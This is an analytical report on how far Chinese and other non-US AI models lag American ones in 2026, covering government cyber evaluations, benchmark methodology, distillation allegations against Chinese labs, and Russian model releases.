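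*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI published a cyber assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September and called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, also tested GLM-5.3 themselves and found strong skills but weak safeguards. This agrees with CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2.

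The series may have stalled since then. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The reports on Chinese models continued over the summer, so any such order either didn't cover them or took effect later.

By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In early December, GLM-5.3 was still the latest Chinese model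 on NIST's list of the centre's publications. CAISI's last overall estimate of the lag, six months for GLM-5.2, therefore predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.4 and MiniMax's M4.

### AISI's cyber tests

AISI uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, which vary in difficulty from ones a data analyst could manage to ones for specialists with ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task. The second is a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model tries to break into. AISI's main range in July was The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts, and AISI records the average number of steps it completes.

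UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, which puts it four months behind. Two teams using largely different tasks matched GLM-5.2 with the same American model, so the four-month figure is more convincing than it would be from either result alone. On the range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI gives the range less weight because it has few ranges and many short tasks. A model may also stall on a range because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step.

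The published lag of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months. Its lag on the range was more than seven months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for cyber skills even when it came out.

AISI's internal tests had found lags of six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. AISI warns that its July result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

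Equal token limits don't account for large differences in price. At advertised rates, a full attempt on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so one attempt with Opus cost as much as about 70 with V4. CAISI found a much smaller difference in cost when it compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model with a similar overall score. V4 cost less on five of seven benchmarks.

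#### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that, on Moonshot's own figures, K3 matched or came just behind the best American models. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to popular benchmarks. A week after the announcement, before Moonshot released the weights, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put K3 well behind the best American models in cyber skills. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

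K3 still beat GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on ExploitBench. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, so differences of two or three points may be due more to the test set-up than to the model. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the range once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times.

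UK AISI and CAISI did not give a lag in months. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot was hosting K3. The model's overall cyber score came only from ExploitBench's 41 tasks, so it had a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In the newest result, from 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's October model with an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports the scores. On a small company network called Doing Life, K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Neither broke into Zero Energy, the hardest range, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and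 GPT-6.2 Astra had both done so by then.

Ten attempts are too few to rank two models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so K3.1 Pro could be clearly better or worse than Mythos 5. The estimated lag of four to five months also depends on which model is used for comparison. If an April model such as Mythos Preview would have done equally well on the new ranges, the lag is closer to six months. UK AISI concludes more cautiously that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

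The comparison was also less controlled than CAISI's usual procedure. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) says AISI used K3.1 Pro through an online service and ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards off.

The table lists the lags that these tests imply.

| Chinese model | Test | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |
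| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
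| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | UK AISI, new ranges | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

Only two of the eight rows cover general capability, and both are for models released in June or earlier. The K3.1 Pro row may overstate how far that model lags in other skills, because Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of its training.

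## Why estimates of the gap disagree

In most of their 2026 tests, CAISI and AISI found Chinese models four to eight months behind. Other published estimates range from near parity to a ten-month gap. One of the lowest is from Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best Chinese model on the Arena leaderboard was 2.7% behind the best American one in March 2026 (summarised in Caixin Global, *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds*, 2026).

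| Estimate | Date | Models compared | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | Best Chinese and best American | Arena rating | 2.7% |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the first closed model to match it | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and earlier closed models | Cyber version of the same index | 6–7 months |
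| Epoch AI | Data to about December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months, average since 2023 |

Most of these figures can be right at the same time because they cover different models, skills and dates. The seven-month average is a poor guide to late 2026 because it includes early 2024, when no Chinese model had yet passed GPT-4 and the lag reached 14 months.

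### How the scores work

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on over 45 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Kimi K2*. It predicts model m's score on benchmark b as:

score = σ(αb(Cm − Db))

Here σ is the same function as in CAISI's method, Cm is the model's capability, and Db is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the capability at which a model scores 50%. The slope αb is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI fits these values in much the same way as CAISI, but it uses whole benchmark scores instead of individual tasks and allows some benchmarks to separate models better than others. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

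Arena has no answer key. It turns users' votes into ratings with a formula like the one in chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400))

Claude Opus 4.6 led in March with 1,503 points, so the 2.7% gap is about 40 points. A gap that size implies that users would prefer Opus's answer to that of ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 about 56% of the time. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing the predicted preferences. The AI Index put DeepSeek's R1 0.4% behind OpenAI's o1 in February 2025, so by this measure Chinese models had lost ground by the time of the "near-parity" headline.

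Artificial Analysis chooses the tests in its Intelligence Index, and their weights, by hand. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) says that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the July 2026 version, and considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability. That seems fair, though a company choosing a model may want a measure of usefulness.

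### Public and private tests

The choice of tests can change the estimated gap by months. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Intelligence Index and calculates lags of 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. CAISI's figures were eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2.

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks compared how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on public and private tests. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. About 110 such measurements gave a current lag of four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private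 ones. Counting only Chinese open-weight models barely changed the results for the period since mid-2024.

The most likely explanation is that labs tune their models to public tests. A lab can train a model on problems that closely resemble a public test, which raises the score more than it improves the model's other work. Few labs seem to misreport their scores. For example, Alibaba reported 71.1% for Qwen3 on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, and Epoch AI measured 70.7%.

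The analysis can't fully separate the effect of privacy from other differences between the tests. All three of its reasoning benchmarks were private, so the longer lag on private tests may be partly a lag in reasoning. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and this may have raised its models' scores. The true difference in lag between public and private tests is therefore probably less than four months.

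Arena ranks models by users' votes. Voters can see whether a web page looks good but can seldom tell whether a long proof is correct, so two models can have similar Arena scores but differ widely in mathematical ability.

### Which models, and with what settings

A comparison of open-weight models leaves out Chinese models that nobody can download. MiniMax's M4, for example, ranked above K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index in December but was still closed. The comparison also includes American models, and until mid-2024 Meta's Llama models kept the open-weight group closer to the frontier than Chinese labs were. This partly explains why Epoch AI found an average open-weight lag of three months from 2023 to October 2025, while its average US–China lag over nearly the same period was seven months.

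Testers also set different token limits, which affects scores. A developer testing its own model has no reason to set a tight limit, but CAISI limits each attempt at SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, to 500,000 tokens, counted by a weighted formula. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, agent software and token limit.

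Benchmarks also become less informative as the leading models all come to score near the top, which Epoch AI finds tends to happen within one to three years. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a different set of benchmarks for each of three periods and times how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the latest period, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. This measures how quickly labs copy an advance, and they can get faster at copying even while the leaders pull further ahead. The paper adds that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on these tests, but that staff at SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Cloutier and his colleagues work, prefer Fable for daily work.

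### Points and months

An estimate in months depends on when an analyst decides that one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average eight ECI points, or four months, behind the best closed one. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about eight points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take about seven months.

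The four-month figure is shorter because Epoch AI used a generous rule for deciding when an open-weight model had matched an older closed one. To allow for the margin of error in ECI scores, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the gap is six months. The six-month figure is better to compare with the seven-month US–China average, for which Epoch AI counted models as equal only if they were within one point of each other. Someone who compared seven months with four would wrongly conclude that the gap had almost halved.

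Estimates also depend on the date of measurement. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model hadn't changed. The lag at release is the fairer measure of the lab, but the later figure is more useful for judging how old the best downloadable model's abilities are.

All of these lags are backward-looking. In July, scaling01 also estimated how long Chinese labs would need to reach the leaders' then-current level. scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in late December, 8.6 months after its announcement. That date now looks too late, because K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5 on the index Raschka uses, and Fable 5 was about level with Mythos Preview on scaling01's figures.

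Gaps in points are even harder to compare over time. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026) but 44 in October, according to Schock's *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (2026). K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader when Willison wrote about its launch, but 11 to 12 points behind by 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). New tests and new American models both contributed. Raschka used the separate Progress Index to avoid this problem.

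Writers can also make the gap look larger or smaller by choosing which unit to quote. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap between the best open and closed models in September at three Intelligence Index points, five ECI points and about 4.4 months, so a writer who wants it to look small can quote the three points.

### Objections to CAISI's figures

CAISI's estimates of the gap are towards the high end, and it is part of a government that wants American models to win. Critics object most to its private tests, such as PortBench, a held-out software test that CAISI wrote. CAISI had not published a full description of PortBench when it released V4 Pro's result, so outsiders couldn't check whether the tasks favoured American models for reasons unrelated to ability.

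The weighting is also open to challenge. CAISI gives its five subject areas equal weight, but in the V4 evaluation cyber and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each. If CAISI applied those weights to the nine benchmarks alone, the three on which V4 did worst made up half of the total. Weighting every benchmark equally would have reduced their share to a third and probably shortened the lag. One of CAISI's charts is also unfair to DeepSeek because it compares the company's chosen benchmarks with only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 lagged, although the same report includes a table of the full results.

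CAISI's main defence is that it committed to the test suite in advance. It therefore could not drop tests on which a Chinese model did well, but it could still have chosen subjects in which testers already expected Chinese models to be weak. CAISI also reproduced the GPQA-Diamond score that DeepSeek reported, which makes a serious fault in how it hosted the model unlikely. That check is less reassuring for agent tasks, because CAISI ran every model with the same generic software instead of each developer's own.

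Results from testers outside the US government are a better defence of CAISI's figures. Cloutier and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months, and CAISI had also found those two models comparable. The 17-benchmark analysis, which used scores from testers other than CAISI, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests. CAICT, a Chinese government institute with the opposite interest, also ranked an American model first in December. CAISI's figures are therefore believable estimates of the lag on hard, unfamiliar tasks, but they probably overstate it for everyday work.

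### Checking a new claim: Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* the next day. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* An analyst could have checked such claims in five steps.

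1. Find the test behind the headline. Axios relied on Arena, where K3 had taken first place in front-end coding, which mostly means building web pages. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives K3's rating as 1,679 and Fable 5's as 1,631. Users should therefore prefer K3's page about 57% of the time, which is a real lead in a narrow skill.

2. Read what the developer claims. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* conceded that the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Sol on 19 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks and Fable on 12. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cyber skills or long documents.

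3. Check the settings. Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort and used different agent software for different models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card also notes that Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks in one test, which may have lowered its score. Extra spending doesn't explain everything, though, because Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost $0.94 per task and Sol $1.04.

4. Look for hard tests that the developer didn't choose. On the most difficult part of FrontierMath, K3 scored about 39%, while some American models came close to 90%. In the test by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. It did much better on a fully private test of office work, where Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) placed it second with 1,543 points to Fable's 1,574. Tuning to public tests therefore can't account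 for all of K3's strong results.

5. Convert the results into months on more than one measure.

| Measure | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | None |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | About 3 months |
| ECI, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 months |
| FrontierMath | More than 7 months |

Raschka calculated the Progress Index lag, counting from the release of the weights. The Intelligence Index and ECI lags come from scaling01. The FrontierMath figure is based on K3 scoring below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

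ECI covers the widest range of skills, so about five months is the best single estimate of K3's gap at launch. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz gave a similar estimate at the time, with a minimum of four months and a median guess of six. He also noted that K3's preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, so analysts following that trend should have expected roughly this result.

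## How much was learned from American models' outputs

Several Chinese labs have trained their models partly on answers from American ones, a technique called distillation. American companies and security agencies have published counts of the queries involved, but nobody has measured how much the answers improved the Chinese models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a trailing lab needs several-fold. That would help the lab stay close to the leaders, but probably wouldn't make up for having a tenth of their computing power.

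### How distillation works

The stronger model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. In the method that Google researchers published in 2015, the student copies the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer. For a language model, the possible answers are the next tokens, and training reduces the loss

L = −Σ pT(v) log pS(v)

Here pT(v) and pS(v) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A customer of a closed model normally receives only the text, so the student learns from the one token y that the teacher produced, with the loss −log pS(y). Models are trained on web pages with the same loss, so in practice distilling a closed model means buying training data that the model generates.

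*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a small academic example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A lab can also use the teacher model to grade the student model's answers or to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

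Distillation is cheaper than discovery because the teacher's developer has already paid for the failed experiments. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, it needs an average of 1,000 attempts in reinforcement learning before it has a success to learn from. A teacher may supply a worked solution in one query, and the lab can reuse that solution to train later models.

American labs routinely distil their own models. Toner (2026) says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models this way. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds the technique widespread in the later training stages of this year's frontier models. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that borrowing goes in both directions, since well-known American developers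 now build products on Chinese open-weight models.

Distillation isn't in itself illegal. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes uses that a model's developer authorises from "adversarial" ones. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. A Chinese lab that trains on Claude's answers therefore breaks a contract. Toner adds that recreating a competitor's training data might count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. LawAI objects that discussions of distillation often assume it is theft. In April 2026, a House committee advanced a bill against distillation, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

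### What the companies and agencies reported

Suspicion of DeepSeek goes back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people they linked to the lab taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes them "with high confidence" to three labs, based on network addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which it traced to named researchers.

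The table converts the counts into tokens, using an assumption of 10,000 tokens per exchange that Epoch AI takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
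| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | Agentic coding, tool use |

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax probably thought the newest outputs were worth having.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. Their joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names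 six Chinese AI firms* rightly stresses that awareness is a weaker claim than direction. The AsiaOne story found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but don't tell companies to distil American models.

Alibaba has plenty of data, yet Anthropic has accused it of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude. This fits poorly with the popular explanation in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, which argues that independent start-ups distill because they lack the data that labs inside large technology companies have.

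### What the counts don't show

A count of exchanges doesn't show how many were used in training. The agencies say MiniMax also used Claude's coding tool for its own software work, which breaches Anthropic's restrictions but isn't distillation. Coding agents also send many requests for a single task. If each task took 50 requests, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to 260,000 worked examples.

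The share of training data is also a poor guide to how much a model learned. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so 34 billion tokens would be about 0.2% of the total. But a few billion well-chosen tokens late in training can change a model a great deal. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to pass much of R1's reasoning on to smaller Qwen models. By that standard, Anthropic's count for DeepSeek is small and its count for MiniMax is very large.

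The advisory's list for DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. It names 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them came out after R1's release in January 2025. Three of those, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August or September 2025, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek could have used the later models to train later versions of V3, but not the original R1, which made the lab famous.

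The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. That data probably cost little by comparison. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000, about 3% of the published figure. American labs' spending on the models that generated the data is a larger omission.

### The replies

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. In an earlier accusation, in July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record (Wallstreetcn's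 *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

Xia's dates make it very unlikely that Fable shaped K3's main training run, but they don't rule out its use in a late round of fine-tuning. At the speed of DeepSeek's V3 run, 2,048 H800s could train a model of K3's size on another 100 billion tokens in about a day, though collecting and checking the data would take longer. The reply also doesn't cover older models, and Anthropic had counted 3.4 million Moonshot exchanges months earlier.

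Outside experts were sceptical too. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's technical innovations. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

Chinese officials have both denied the charge and defended the practice. The Commerce Ministry called the September allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the allegations (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A translator's note to the ministry's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* identifies both the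 denial and the defense in the ministry's July statement on K3. In private talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials reportedly said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing concrete.

The ministry has a point about double standards, and Chen and Li's complaint that the advisory offers no evidence is partly fair. The advisory names models and dates, but outsiders can't inspect the logs behind them. Still, three American companies separately reported such campaigns, and Chinese researchers describe distilling American models in their own papers. The scale and effect of the distillation remain uncertain.

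### How much of the progress it explains

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and each side has an interest in the answer it gave. Toner, who runs a Georgetown University research centre and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main factor.

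Chinese papers contain methods that no amount of querying could have supplied, because a model's answers don't reveal how its developer trained it. One is DeepSeek's GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer i with reward ri gets the score

Ai = (ri − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely. Earlier methods needed a second large model to estimate how good an answer should be, while GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers. Another DeepSeek method, multi-head latent attention, compresses the record a model keeps of earlier tokens to save memory.

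DeepSeek's R1 report also described R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples from a teacher model. During this training, its score on a mathematics contest rose from about 16% to over 70%. This is good evidence that DeepSeek could produce reasoning without copying it, but it is not conclusive, because DeepSeek has acknowledged that web pages in the underlying model's training data contained answers by OpenAI's models.

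Such leakage also weakens the tests that outsiders can run. Some analysts compare which phrases different models overuse, and their comparisons suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic trained its models on DeepSeek's data.

Epoch AI considered three ways for a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing power to keep up. The lab could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on their models' outputs. Richer labs can do the first two just as well, so only the third clearly favours the follower. The evidence on its size is patchy:

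- When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the saving in computing power was several-fold on GPQA, a science test, and far larger on MATH, a set of contest problems.
- The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept most of R1's score on MATH (83.9% against 97.3%). On GPQA it fell from 71.5% to 33.8%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give.
- Olmo 3, an open model from an American institute, beat similar open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe.

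Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it. To put that in months, suppose the leaders' effective computing power, which combines more chips with better methods, grows tenfold a year. A lab with a tenth as much would be 12 months behind. If distillation cut that gap by a factor of three, the lab would be about six months behind, since log10(10/3) ≈ 0.52 of a year. That is close to what CAISI measured for GLM-5.2, but the growth rate and the factor of three are both assumptions, so the match proves little.

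Distillation's effect may be shrinking. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert argues that distillation matters most early in post-training, when a lab gives its model a first set of worked examples in a new field. The lab then does a lot of reinforcement learning, which now contributes more to the final performance than it used to. Lambert adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that at least one lab saw the choice of teacher differently.

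Chinese models trail American ones by longer on held-out tests than on public benchmarks. Distillation could explain this, because a model trained on another model's outputs can learn its answers to familiar problems without gaining its broader ability. Ordinary tuning to public benchmarks would explain it equally well.

Calling distillation the "main reason" therefore goes beyond the evidence. It is safer to call it one factor among several, though that may understate its importance, because a threefold saving in compute would help a lab as much as tripling its chips.

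### What it means for forecasts

A lab that depends on distillation can't start learning from a teacher model until it has access to it, so it should lag behind the teacher by at least the time it takes to collect outputs, train on them and release the result. The smallest gap Epoch AI found between the best American and Chinese models from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was four months. That is consistent with a minimum lag of a few months, but a shortage of chips would also keep a lab from catching up.

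The floor applies only to abilities that come from the teacher. Reinforcement learning can make a student better than its teacher on tasks where software can check the answers. If a Chinese model reached a new high on a broad held-out benchmark before any American model did, the floor would clearly not apply to the lab that made it.

Kratsios has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting the practice (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). An analyst could test this after a date when access to American models is known to have fallen. If labs depend on distillation, the models they train afterwards should slip more in coding and tool use, which Anthropic says all three campaigns targeted, than in other skills. Comparing skills within a lab is better than comparing labs, because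 tighter chip rules could slow a whole lab at the same time. Labs that never distilled are also hard to find. The agencies didn't name Meituan, for example, but its researchers have published work that used GPT-4o to help train a smaller model.

Even if follower labs lost all access to American models' outputs, the effect would take time to appear. They would keep the data they have already collected, and they could train on the outputs of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. American labs could also withhold their best models for longer. Followers would then have nothing new to query, but a lag measured from release dates wouldn't include the extra time the leaders had held their models back.

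No slowdown is visible so far. MiniMax, the heaviest user of Claude in Anthropic's February account, had the highest-ranked Chinese model on the Intelligence Index in December. This is only weak evidence that MiniMax can do without Claude, because nobody outside the two companies knows whether it lost access.

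## Russia, Iran and other states under sanctions

Russia has no frontier lab, but Sber and Yandex train their own large language models. Sber's own test scores put its newest model, GigaChat 4, roughly 10 to 17 months behind the leading American models. Iran, Belarus and North Korea mostly use or adapt models that others have published.

### The Russian labs and their newest models

Sber, Russia's largest bank, released GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026. *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the model has 708 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion for each token. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, modify and sell it, while the smaller GigaChat 4 37B has a more restrictive licence. Sber claims the model can work on a task in the background for several hours, checking and correcting its own results, according to *Сбербанк представил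 GigaChat 4* (CNews, 2026).

Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, published an 80-billion-parameter model the same month. It is a base model, trained to predict text but not yet trained further to work as a useful assistant. The company's Alice assistant has relied on closed models. T-Bank, an online bank, publishes the T-pro series.

| Developer | Model | Parameters (active per token) | Licence | Starting point, by the developer's account |
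|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sber | GigaChat 4 (November 2026) | 708 billion (41 billion) | MIT | Sber's own training |
| Yandex | AliceAI-Foundation (November 2026) | 80 billion (3 billion) | Apache 2.0 | Random values |
| Yandex | Alice AI LLM (October 2025) | 235 billion (22 billion) | Closed | Alibaba's Qwen3 |
| T-Bank | T-pro 2.0 (2025) | 32 billion (all) | Apache 2.0 | Alibaba's Qwen3 |

### Trained from scratch or adapted?

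A company that starts from another developer's weights doesn't have to do most of the training itself. Alibaba used about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train the Qwen3 model that Yandex adapted in 2025. Yandex's new model took about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifteenth as much. Training a model from scratch therefore shows that a developer can carry out the whole process, but the model need not be large or expensive.

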